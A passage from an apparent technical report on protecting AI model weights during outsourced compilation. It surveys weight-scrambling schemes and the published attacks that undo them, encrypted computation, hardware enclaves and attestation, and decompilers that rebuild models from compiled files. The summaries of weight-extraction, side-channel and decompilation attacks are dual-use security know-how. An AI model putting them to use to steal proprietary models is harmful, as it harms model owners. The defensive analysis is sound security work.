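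The obvious weakness of scrambling is that a thief can use the model without unscrambling it. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) notes that stolen shuffled weights still do the original job even if the attacker never learns their order, because consecutive layers share the same shuffling.

Scrambling also leaves the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights unchanged, which can identify the unit. The products were 1 · 3 = 3 for the first unit and −2 · 1 = −2 for the second. After scrambling, they are −10 · 0.2 = −2 and 2 · 1.5 = 3, the same two numbers in the other order. If the owner had started from a public model whose units had products of 2.9 and −2.1, anyone could match the scrambled units to the public ones and work out the approximate scaling factors.

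A real unit has hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, which together can be pictured as an arrow. Rescaling changes the arrow's length but not its direction, and fine-tuning a public model usually turns it only a little. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the corresponding changes for transformers, where a pair of weight matrices can be changed together by a reordering, a rescaling or a more general invertible matrix without affecting the output. It bases its watermark on what these changes preserve.

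Rescaling can reduce the precision of the quantization it was meant to allow. In the example, the incoming weights lie between −2 and 2, so an 8-bit increment is about 0.016. After scrambling, they reach −10, and the increment grows to about 0.079. For the unit that was multiplied by only 2, this is equivalent to an increment of 0.039 in the original weights, which is 2.5 times as coarse as before. Giving each unit its own increment avoids the problem, if the chip supports it.

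### Scrambling with a secret repair step

To stop the scrambled copy from working, the owner has to damage the model and keep secret how to repair it. Researchers have developed many such schemes for models that run on customers' devices. An enclave on the device holds the secret, and a fast but untrusted graphics processor multiplies by the scrambled weights. The enclave then corrects each result. None of these schemes was designed for compilation, but a compilation service would receive much the same information as the graphics processor.

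Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight changes in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π.

Here W holds the real weights, with one column per unit. S changes a small share of the entries, L is a mask built from a few directions, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. The enclave can undo all four with little computation. Adding an independent random number to every weight would be much more secure, but removing that mask would take the enclave as much computation as doing the whole multiplication. An owner could reasonably remove such a mask once, after compilation, but the service would then be working on what looks like random numbers, which is effectively the same as using placeholder weights.

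Attackers have repeatedly exploited how little computation these changes involve. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack that removes the added masks and then compares each recovered filter with those of a public model. The attack put more than 95% of the filters back in the right position.

ArrowCloak (2025) was meant to stop this kind of matching. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column, so that the columns' directions no longer resemble the public model's. But *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can estimate the secret vector's direction because thousands of columns are shifted along it. The attack removes that shared direction and then matches the columns as before. It got 99.92–100% of the matches right without querying the model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals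 on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers also based a cryptographic argument on Learning with Errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard, but to use it as evidence of security, a designer must show that anyone who can break the new scheme could also solve Learning with Errors. ArrowCloak's designers instead rewrote their own equation in a similar form, which Liu and colleagues say proves nothing about how hard the scheme is to break.

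Using more shared directions makes the stolen copy less faithful to the original, but gives the enclave much more to store and correct. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 512 in a language model with 768-dimensional layers, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 96% to 48%, about chance on a test with two possible answers. The attack still matched 99.98% of the columns.

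Zhou and colleagues attacked the whole formula at once by comparing several scrambled versions of the same weights, each made with fresh secrets, to separate the weights from the masks. They then matched the columns to a public model and repaired the remaining errors by training on at most 1% of the original amount of task data. The copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for the unscrambled weights and 63% for a copy made from only the public model and the same training data.

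This attack needs four versions of the model, each scrambled differently, so sending the service a single scrambled model doesn't supply enough. An owner who compiles for four different chips and scrambles the model afresh each time does supply enough. Reusing the same secrets would avoid that, though Liu and colleagues' attack on ArrowCloak needs only one version.

These attacks need a public relative to match against, and a model trained from scratch has none. But an attacker who can watch the model run can use other attacks. The attack on shuffled transformers feeds in the same prompt many times, lines up the shuffled values inside the model and solves linear equations for the weights. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) breaks a design that relies on shuffling to hide the weights while the model runs partly under encryption. Its attack needs one more query per layer than there are weights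 in a filter, or 5,712 queries for all 21 convolutions of a small ResNet.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on systems that reuse a fixed stock of prepared noise. The attacker recovers the system's secret orderings one layer at a time, until all the weights are exposed. Such attacks matter for compilation when the service also runs test inputs through the model, as Qualcomm's does.

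### Newer schemes and what they cost

Zhou and colleagues propose their own repair, which mixes several columns together and several rows together. When they ran their attack against it, the stolen copies' average accuracy fell to 62%, no better than that of copies made without the scrambled weights. They did not adapt the attack to the new defence or test any others, and they do not claim that the defence is secure in general. Their prototype took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT, about the same as ArrowCloak. The graphics processor took less than 5 of those milliseconds, and the rest went on scrambling, moving data and correcting results.

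*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) also protects weights on customers' devices. It splits every convolution filter into a part of its own and a part built from shared filters, then adds decoy filters and shuffles everything. The enclave keeps the information needed to reassemble the results. Accuracy was unchanged in all the paper's tests. Throughput fell to about 71% of what a plain system with an enclave and a graphics processor achieved, though the paper lists speeds only for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The method covers only ordinary convolutions, so it would not protect a transformer.

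In tests by Zheng and colleagues, thieves did worse with the scrambled weights than without them. But to save time, the scrambling algorithm subtracts the same combination of shared filters from every filter in a layer. Subtracting one scrambled filter from another therefore cancels that combination and leaves the difference between the two originals, apart from the order of the channels. Zheng and colleagues did not test this attack.

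*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system from ByteDance and Nanjing University designed instead to hide a customer's prompts and answers from the server that runs the language model. "Covariant" means that the customer changes the data and the weights together so that the changes cancel out. The customer secretly renumbers the vocabulary, so that the number for "cat" might now stand for "seven", and reorders the matching weights in the same way. Added noise and pairs of matrices that cancel each other make the renumbering harder to discover.

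DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights, ran about as fast with AloePri as without it and lost at most 3.5% in accuracy. Smaller models sometimes lost more, with one version of Qwen3 dropping from 90% to 82% on a test of physical common sense. The most successful matching attack recovered less than 5% of the tokens on the DeepSeek model but 25% on another Qwen3 model.

AloePri is the most convenient of these schemes for a compiler because it needs no enclave and leaves the model in a form that ordinary software can run. But an owner of secret weights can't rely on the published results, because Lin and colleagues assume that the server may know the original model, and they measure how many words an attacker recovers, not how useful the weights are to a thief. They also say that the method offers adjustable security against limited attackers and no guarantee against the worst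 case.

### A stricter definition of secrecy

All these schemes were secure against the attacks their designers had thought of. Cryptographers use a definition of security that also covers unknown attacks. Under this definition, a scheme is secure if the service could have produced, by itself, an equally convincing record of everything it sees during the job.

More exactly, the owner first decides what the service may know, for instance the graph G and the sizes of its arrays. The weights W are secret if an efficient program, called a simulator, can use only the permitted information to produce a fake record that no efficient test can reliably tell from a real one:

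View(G, W) ≈ Sim(G).

If the service could extract something about the weights from the real record, it could extract the same thing from the fake. But the fake was made without the weights, so it contains no information about them.

The scrambled network with two units fails this test because its record always contains the products 3 and −2, which a simulator without the weights could only guess. Counting the candidate networks would not reveal this problem. The scaling factors can be any positive numbers, so infinitely many original networks fit the scrambled one, but anyone with a similar public model can approximately identify the right one. Gao and colleagues' counts for Proteus have the same weakness.

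Placeholder weights pass the simulation test easily because the simulator can draw random numbers of the right sizes, just as the owner did. The record therefore contains no information about the real weights. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as nothing else in the upload depends on the weights, such as a pattern of pruned connections. For secrecy alone, placeholders take the least work and give the strongest protection. Encryption is worth considering only if the service must work on the real values, or if the architecture is secret as well.

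### Compiling a model that the service cannot read

With homomorphic encryption, anyone can add or multiply two encrypted values, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference*, use it to run an image classifier whose weights and input are both encrypted. Their encryption supports a fixed number of levels of operations, and each layer uses two, so a ten-layer network needs 20 levels. The encryption settings alone therefore reveal something about the architecture, and Liu and Zhang allow the server to know the number and sizes of the layers.

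Encrypting only the weights leaves the operations and connections visible, because the server needs instructions for which encrypted numbers to add and which to multiply.

A compiler working on encrypted weights could fold a normalization into a layer with a few multiplications, but the owner can do that in moments without the service. Quantization requires finding the largest weight and rounding all the others, and comparisons and rounding are much slower than addition under most forms of encryption. In pruning, the decision about which weights to remove would itself be encrypted, so the service could not use it to leave out the corresponding code.

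In principle the owner could encrypt the graph too, and the service could run its entire compiler on the encrypted graph. Since any node could be any operation, the compiler would have to check every rule against every node. With 200 rules and room for 1,000 nodes, a single pass would take 200,000 encrypted checks, most of them for rules that don't apply. The service would learn only the graph's maximum size, and the owner would decrypt the compiled file.

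Even this compiler could not tune the model by timed trials, because the service has to run readable code to measure its speed. A chip can't execute encrypted instructions, and the time a server takes to process them under encryption doesn't show how fast the decrypted code would run on a phone. The service could measure common operations in advance and let the encrypted compiler look up estimates, but these are less accurate than timed trials. The owner could instead run the trials on its own devices, but that takes away one of the main reasons for using the service.

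Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. A common technique splits each number into random-looking shares. For example, a weight of 7 might be split into 52 and −45, held by two separate computers. If the shares are drawn properly, neither reveals anything about the weight on its own. This technique could hide the model from the service and the compiler from the owner during compilation, which would also address the service's fear of piracy. However, the computers have to exchange data constantly, some versions are secure only if the operators do not collude, and the difficulty with timed trials remains.

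Program obfuscation would let the service give the model's owner a compiler that runs normally but hides how it works. The owner would run it on their own machines, so the model would never leave them. Obfuscating the model instead wouldn't work, because a compiler can't optimize operations it can't recognize. Cryptographers have proved that perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs, and the weaker kinds they can build in theory are far too slow for a program as large as a compiler.

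| Method | What the service would learn | What the owner would learn | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Graph and array sizes | The compiled file | Slow rounding and comparisons |
| Homomorphic encryption of graph and weights | An upper limit on size | The compiled file | Every rule runs everywhere, and timed trials are impossible |
| Multi-party computation | The same as with homomorphic encryption | The compiled file | Heavy communication |
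| Obfuscated compiler, run by the owner | Nothing | The compiled files and how the compiler behaves | No practical way to build one |

Models run slowly under encryption. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption to classify images with SqueezeNet, a deliberately small network. Each image takes 2.8 seconds with a graphics processor and requires 420 MiB of communication. Language models are much slower. According to Lin and colleagues, BumbleBee takes about 8 minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, so a 100-token answer would take more than 13 hours. Compiling a model under encryption is harder than running one, because a compiler constantly searches, compares and chooses, while a running model repeats the same arithmetic for every input.

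Nobody appears to have published a model compiler that works on encrypted models. Some compilers have similar-sounding descriptions, but they read an unencrypted program and produce one that will later run on encrypted data. *Silenzio* (2025), a system for training small networks under encryption, uses one called Concrete, which reads the whole calculation unencrypted and runs sample inputs through it to find the range of every intermediate value. Even with this access, compiling a full training step at once took too long to be feasible, so *Silenzio* compiles each layer separately.

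## Compiling inside protected hardware

An enclave avoids the obstacles that make encrypted compilation impractical, but the owner has to trust the hardware. The owner sends the model encrypted, and inside the enclave the compiler reads ordinary numbers. It can compare and round them at close to normal speed, and it can time the code it produces on a real chip.

### How an enclave works

A computer's operator can normally read everything in its memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and decrypts the data only for the enclave's own code. The operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can read only encrypted data. The processor also turns off debugging tools that could be used to watch the code run. The operator can still pause the enclave or switch off the machine.

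Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program, which developers have to rewrite for it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an existing compiler can run there with few changes. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves work in a similar way but rely on components outside the main processor, and *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) rates them slightly weaker for that reason.

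Encrypted memory is not enough by itself, because the operator could load a program that copies the model out. The owner therefore needs to know what code is inside. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures each piece of software by calculating its hash, and chains the hashes together. After component cᵢ loads, the measurement becomes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any component changes every measurement after it, and with a good hash function nobody can find different software that gives the same final value.

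To produce an attestation, the hardware signs the final measurement together with a fresh random number sent by the owner, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each of its recent AI chips during manufacture and never exposes it to software.

The owner then releases the model's decryption key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), describes how. The enclave generates a temporary public and private key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in the attestation. The owner's key management system, a program that protects keys and controls who may use them, checks the attestation. It then encrypts the model's key with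 the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave.

Signing the public key along with the measurement stops the operator from attaching its own public key to a genuine attestation and receiving the model's key.

The key management system can run in the owner's cloud account, on a machine the owner controls, or inside the enclave. A cloud account is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access rules and decrypt the model. For a single compile job, the owner's machine seems the best choice, since it only has to release one key and can then go offline. The owner would still have to write the attestation checks correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is difficult.

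The owner also needs to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. If the owner still approves an old version of the software with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key.

### The steps of a confidential compile job

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system for running models, but a compile job could use the same parts. Their design treats the software in the enclave's starting image as public, because anyone who has the image can take it apart. A secret compiler therefore can't be part of the image. It has to arrive encrypted, just as the model does, and a small public program called a loader can receive both:

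1. The service starts an enclave containing only the loader and connects a protected accelerator, the chip that will run the timed trials.
2. The hardware signs attestations for the enclave and the accelerator. The owner and the service both check them.
3. The service sends its compiler, encrypted for the loader.
4. The owner sends the model and any sample data, encrypted for the loader, with the owner's own public key in the same package.
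5. The loader decrypts everything and runs the compiler in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network connection. The compiler fuses, folds, quantizes and times the model as usual.
6. The loader encrypts the compiled file with the owner's public key, passes it out and shuts the enclave down.

The service can compile the model inside protected hardware without seeing the model or giving the owner the compiler. That would suit a firm that keeps its compiler proprietary, as OctoML did.

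The loader could also encrypt the compiled file for the separate enclave that will run the model. No readable copy would then exist outside protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention such an arrangement for models dangerous enough that even the owner's staff should not have direct access to the weights.

An owner could also try to steal the service's compiler by submitting a malformed model. The model might exploit a bug in the compiler's import code, take control of the sandbox and copy the compiler into the "compiled file". The service couldn't detect this by inspecting the file, because only the owner can decrypt it. Importing the model in a separate sandbox and limiting the size of the output would make this theft harder.

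### Vouching for a compiler the owner cannot see

A measurement identifies the compiler but doesn't show what it does. The compiler has to read the model, and the compiler's author also operates the machine that hosts the enclave. Even without a network connection, a malicious compiler could signal to the operator by varying how long it runs, how much memory it uses or when it sends commands to the accelerator. Encrypting those commands hides their contents but not their timing.

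If the compiler could leak 1,000 bits per second this way, a 10-kilobyte description of an architecture would take 80 seconds to leak, while seven billion 8-bit weights would take almost two years. Covert signals therefore threaten the architecture far more than the weights. The loader could pad the compiled file to a standard size and release it at a fixed time, but disguising the pattern of commands during the timed trials would be harder.

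Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the parties to a confidential deployment can agree on which signed software to run, which network connections to allow and what to log, instead of showing each other all their source code. It adds that high-security deployments may still need a source code review or an outside audit, and that Nvidia's technology doesn't protect against malicious software in the enclave. For a secret compiler, the obvious solution is to have an auditor trusted by both sides read the source code under a confidentiality agreement.

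However, the auditor reads source code, while the enclave runs a program built from it. Whoever controls the build can add code that isn't in the source. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders on a software company's build server inserted a backdoor into its updates without changing the source code in its repository. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite a 2016 security talk about enclave build tools that developers had downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

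One remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so that several parties can build it and compare the results. The owner can't do this without the compiler's source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or relying on a program that a third party has already checked. Attestable Builds proposes building the software inside an enclave.

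### Attestable Builds

Hugenroth and colleagues presented this system at the CCS security conference in 2025. It lets someone who receives a program check which source code it came from, without repeating the build or seeing the source.

Reproducible builds already allow this for open software, but they take a lot of work. Timestamps, file order and digital signatures can make two builds differ. The Linux distribution Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2.0% of the packages in its 2023 release were still not reproducible.

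In Attestable Builds, a fresh enclave starts from a public image containing a sandbox and a trusted program called the Enclave Client. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, then reports their hash to the Enclave Client before starting the build. The Enclave Client accepts only the first source hash, so malicious build instructions can't change the record of the inputs afterward.

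When the build finishes, the sandbox reports the hash of the resulting program. It could report a false hash, but the user's check would then fail because the hash wouldn't match the file they received. The hardware then signs a certificate covering the enclave's measurement, the source hash and the program's hash. The operator publishes the certificate and destroys the enclave.

The certificate goes into a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no undetected changes or deletions. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single value covers the whole list. To prove that one entry is present, the log's operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of a million entries requires about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A second proof shows that today's list extends yesterday's. Independent witnesses compare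 what they receive, in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

A user could check the certificate without the log. But the log also carries warnings about vulnerable hardware, and it lets a developer notice when someone else is using their signing key.

Hugenroth and colleagues built 11 programs using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, including the Linux kernel, the large compiler Clang and five Debian packages that are not reproducible. The table compares an ordinary server with two versions of the enclave, one of them hardened with gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system.

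| Set-up | All 11 programs | Clang | Neovim, a text editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary server | 1 h 22 min | 54 min | 185 s |
| Enclave, standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 63 min (+18%) | 167 s (−10%) |
| Enclave, hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min (+62%) | 79 min (+48%) | 312 s (+69%) |

The paper's introduction reports a maximum overhead of 68% with a hardened sandbox. Starting an enclave adds about 42 seconds to each build, although the service can avoid most of the wait by keeping some enclaves ready. Neovim was probably faster in the standard enclave because the enclave keeps all its files in memory.

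Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration. Hugenroth and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It found attacks only when they left out the verification steps. This analysis assumes the enclave hardware is sound.

The most direct way to apply this method to confidential compilation is to build the service's compiler with it. The auditor approves a particular version of the source code, and the certificate ties that version to the program the loader runs.

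### Adapting attestable builds to secret models

The system could also compile a model instead of source code, and the certificate would then show which compiler had processed which model. Hugenroth and colleagues leave confidentiality out of their design because they assume the source code is not secret, but they note that enclaves can provide it and that the system could be adapted. Adapting it for models would require substantial changes.

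In the prototype, software outside the enclave passes in a short-lived access token for the source code repository. The operator can see the token and could use it to download the source, so a secret model would have to be delivered using the key release described above.

The public log could also betray the architecture. If an entry contains an ordinary hash of the graph file, anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. The attack on Proteus left 61 billion candidates for ResNet, and a computer that assembles and hashes ten million candidates per second would get through them in under two hours. The owner can prevent this by publishing a commitment

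C = H(r ‖ model),

where r is a long random number that the owner keeps secret. Nobody can test a guess without r, and the owner can later reveal r and the model to an auditor.

The sandbox would need stricter limits than in Attestable Builds, where it stops the build from tampering with the record but lets it use the network and publish its own result. A model compiler's ordinary log lists layers and array sizes, and its error messages may name an unusual operation. To keep the model secret, the sandbox would have to cut the network connection before the model arrived and encrypt all logs and messages so that only the owner could read them.

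Besides a commitment to the model, the certificate would have to include the compiler's hash and settings, and a commitment to any sample data used for quantization. Anyone who later wanted to know how the compiled file was produced would need all of these.

One advantage of attestation for model compilation is that no one has to repeat the build to check it. Reproducible builds are hard to achieve because small variations in timing can lead a compiler to choose different code on each run. But an attestable build's certificate wouldn't prove that the compiler made no mistakes.

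The last change is to add an accelerator, which the prototype lacks. A compiler that tunes by timing trial runs needs the kind of chip the model will run on.

### Which accelerators have a protected mode

Moving the model from an enclave to an ordinary accelerator would expose it in transit and on the chip. The accelerator therefore needs its own protected memory and attestation, and an encrypted connection to the enclave on the main processor. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three of the company's chip families that support this.

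| Family | Protected set-up | Traffic between accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One chip, or eight in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight chips | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A rack of 72 chips | Encrypted |

A smaller Blackwell chip, the RTX PRO 6000, also has a protected mode. Protected mode on Hopper and Blackwell requires a main processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Support for several Blackwell chips at once is recent, since the release notes from Nvidia (2025) still listed a limit of one chip per protected virtual machine.

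Rubin encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, as VentureBeat reported. Nvidia said in May 2026 that Rubin was ramping into full production, and one of its executives later named Amazon and Google Cloud as production users (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*). Their use of Rubin in production doesn't mean that either company rents out the protected mode.

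In October 2026 Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading AI models run them on other companies' dedicated servers while keeping the models protected, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means the customer gets the whole machine instead of a virtual one.

These chips are all for servers and workstations. Compiling for phones is harder to protect, because Qualcomm's service times models on real phones and Qualcomm describes no comparable protection for them. The enclave could do the rest of the work and send an unprotected phone only the code for the timed trials, with random numbers in place of the weights. This would keep the weights secret, but the code would reveal much of the architecture.

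### Profiling and timing in protected mode

Engineers often tune code with performance counters, which record events inside a chip, such as how long its processing units wait for data. These records could reveal secrets, so Nvidia's hardware disables the counters in protected mode. Nvidia's *Known Issues* confirms that Nsight Compute, the company's main tool for analyzing individual operations, doesn't work in any confidential mode. A developer mode allows profiling, but a chip in that mode fails attestation, so the owner's key management system should not release the key.

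Timed trials need only a reliable clock, not counters, but in August 2025 protected mode did not support the standard function for measuring time on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 an Nvidia developer, dhansen-nvidia (2026), proposed that the automatic tuner in one of the company's tools for running language models instead read a clock on the chip before and after each trial. By July, Nvidia reported that FlashInfer, a library of fast operations for language models, used the same clock to choose the fastest code in protected mode.

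An automatic compiler can therefore tune a secret model, but an engineer working by hand loses the most useful tools. Manual tuning would be difficult even with those tools, because letting an engineer examine the model would defeat the purpose of the enclave.

The fastest code in protected mode may not be the fastest outside it. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured the speed of two ways of moving data from the main processor to a B300. Normally, "pinned" memory, which the accelerator can read directly, reaches 55.7 gigabytes per second, compared with 19.2 for ordinary memory. In protected mode, pinned memory fell to between 4 and 11, while ordinary memory reached 15. A compiler that tuned this choice inside an enclave would therefore pick ordinary memory, which would be slower if the model later ran without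 protection.

Blackwell's protected mode also turns off multicast, a feature that lets the switch connecting several accelerators add up their results, so a compiler can't time code that depends on it in that mode. The problem should be smaller for calculations within a single chip, because protected mode barely slows arithmetic.

### What protected mode costs

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, so they know the technology well and have an interest in its success. They found that most of the overhead comes from communication. The accelerator can't read the enclave's memory directly, so all data and commands pass encrypted through a shared staging area. On a B300, starting one operation and waiting for the result took 55 microseconds in protected mode and 14 without it.

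A fourfold slowdown matters little in a tuning job that lasts hours. A compiler that tries 10,000 versions 100 times each starts a million operations. Protected mode adds 41 microseconds to each, or 41 seconds in total. Loading a terabyte of weights over the fastest available path would take about 67 seconds instead of 18.

Protected mode can slow the finished model much more, depending on the software. Using software it had adapted to protected mode, Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the B300 with a large version of the language model Qwen 3.5. Nvidia's announcement cites up to 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across its published tests was about 4%. Verma and Drean tested unadapted software and found that the delay between words more than doubled when a model on eight B300 chips served one user at a time. With 32 users and long prompts, the delay rose by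 49%.

They also measured training, which ran 18% to 32% slower. The slowdown matters to an owner who wants the service to retrain a model briefly after pruning it.

### Attacks and the need to trust the manufacturer

Enclaves have a long history of successful attacks, many using side channels, which reveal secrets through timing, memory access or other effects of a calculation. Researchers repeatedly extracted secrets from SGX this way. Newer designs that protect whole virtual machines can reserve processor cores for one customer, which makes such attacks harder, but Hugenroth and colleagues cite several successful attacks on these designs too. Nvidia lists side channels among the threats its protected mode doesn't cover.

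Side channels are a particular concern when the architecture is secret. The Cache Telepathy attack used one to infer the sizes of a network's matrices, and a compiler runs many calculations of those sizes during its timed trials. Even an honest compiler could therefore leak some of the architecture.

Physical attacks have become a more serious problem since late 2025. Hugenroth and colleagues had written that memory encryption typically resists even probes on the connection between processor and memory. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device on that connection, built from parts costing less than $1,000. The recent Intel and AMD processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recover secret keys from enclaves by recording the encrypted traffic. Two related attacks on older memory, WireTap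 and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before.

The stolen keys included ones used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that an unprotected computer is running the approved software in an enclave. The owner's key management system will then send that computer the model's key. Protected accelerators don't solve this, because they rely on a sound enclave on the main processor.

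Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. Nvidia's description of its protected mode also excludes physical attacks. This limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but in confidential compilation the service is one of the parties the owner wants to keep out. If the service owns the servers, it has the physical access needed for such attacks. An owner would do better to insist on a machine in a data centre that the service doesn't control, and to check which machine it is without relying on the attestation.

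Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models whose theft would be most dangerous. One of the report's conditions is that the enclave has protections against physical attack. After TEE.fail, a model owner can't assume that the kinds of processors the researchers attacked meet that condition.

The owner also has to trust the manufacturers, which install or certify the signing keys and write much of the firmware. Verma and Drean could trace some delays only as far as Nvidia's closed firmware. Nvidia has bought OctoAI, CentML and Deci, so the compilation service and the maker of the protected accelerator could be the same company. An enclave would still help protect the model from a curious employee of that company, but would give little protection against the company itself.

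Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in enclaves from different manufacturers and comparing the resulting files. The result is then trustworthy if at least one of the enclaves is sound. But an owner who sends a secret model to all of them needs every enclave to be sound, because any broken one can leak it.

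## What the compiled file gives away

Keeping a model secret during compilation achieves little if a competitor can reconstruct it from the compiled file. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Someone who recovers the original graph and weights can also retrain the model, move it to other hardware, study anything new in its design or find inputs that fool it.

Compilers such as TVM can turn a model into an executable, a program that runs on its own. Decompilers translate machine code back into a form an engineer can read, and researchers have built some specifically for neural networks.

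### How to decompile a model

The compiler turns each operation, or each group of fused operations, into a function. A decompiler has to work out what each function does, which sizes and settings it uses, and how the functions connect. It then copies out the weights. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this with standard reverse-engineering software and a general language model, GPT-4o.

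NeuroDeX first reads the sizes of the arrays each function uses. These appear as plain numbers in files compiled by TVM, because the code checks that each array has the expected size. In one example, NeuroDeX converts an array size of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4 to 1 × 112 × 28 × 28. TVM had split 112 channels into 28 groups of four to suit the processor, and NeuroDeX multiplies 28 by four to recover the original number.

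The sizes alone identify some operations, including convolutions. For others, such as activations, NeuroDeX gives GPT-4o the decompiled code and a short list of candidates to choose from. To find out what the compiler fused into a convolution, NeuroDeX runs the program and follows each stored array to the first multiplication or addition that uses it.

A convolution's remaining settings follow from

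O = ⌊(I + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1,

where I and O are the heights of the input and output, and K is the height of the filter. S is the stride, meaning how far the filter moves at each step, and P is the number of rows of padding at each edge. The brackets mean rounding down. The toy model's convolution slides a filter 3 pixels high over a picture 32 pixels high and returns 32 rows. A stride of 1 without padding would give 30 rows, while a stride of 1 with one row of padding gives 32. NeuroDeX tries small values first, so it would settle on these.

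Optimization sometimes makes the settings easier to find. For example, average pooling over a 7 × 7 window divides by 49. The compiler replaces this division with multiplication by 0.020408, and that constant reveals the window size.

To find the connections, NeuroDeX runs the program once and records where in memory each function reads and writes. If one function writes to the address another reads from, the two are connected. Any input of the right size works, because these networks perform every operation regardless of the input. NeuroDeX copies the weights from memory in the same way and puts them back in their original order.

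### How well it works

Li and colleagues tested 96 compiled files made from 12 image networks. They used several versions of TVM and of Glow, an older compiler whose code is now archived. Some TVM files had no optimization and others had the maximum. The files ran on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers, or 64-bit ARM processors, the usual kind in phones.

NeuroDeX identified 99.22% of the operators in the TVM files and 97.62% in the Glow files. Someone had to read the code to find half of the recognition errors. After Li and colleagues corrected the errors, the rebuilt versions of all 88 unquantized models gave the same answers as the originals. For the four networks they timed, identifying the operators and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes.

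The attack's accuracy depends on the language model used. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4.1 recognized at least 97% of the operators, while the weaker GPT-4o mini recognized only 31% to 37% on Glow files. The attack has therefore probably become easier as language models have improved.

Models were harder to rebuild from quantized files. Across eight such files, the rebuilt model chose the same class as the compiled one for 72% of the pictures on average. The file contains the integer weights, but the factors that convert them back are easy to confuse with other multiplications. When the compiler had used a single factor for the whole model, agreement fell as low as 26.4%.

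When each layer had its own factor, NeuroDeX learned the missing factors from the compiled model's answers to a set of pictures, and agreement was at least 73%. Training every weight from scratch, with the same graph and 5,000 pictures, gave at most 0.6% agreement, so most of the information came from the file, not the queries.

Li and colleagues left language models for later work. Software that runs language models usually keeps the weights in a separate file, which makes them easier to copy. The tests covered only ordinary processors. A file compiled for a phone's neural unit might be harder to decode, especially if the chip maker doesn't publish the unit's instructions.

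Earlier decompilers could do less. DnD (2022) and NeuroScope (2025) worked on several kinds of processor but couldn't properly handle optimized files. LibSteal (2023) and a tool by Shi and colleagues (2024) recovered models less accurately. BTD (2023) handled optimized files, but only for x86 processors. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM reappeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it recognized an average of 55% to 80% of the operators in TVM files, depending on the version and optimization level.

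### Making the file harder to read

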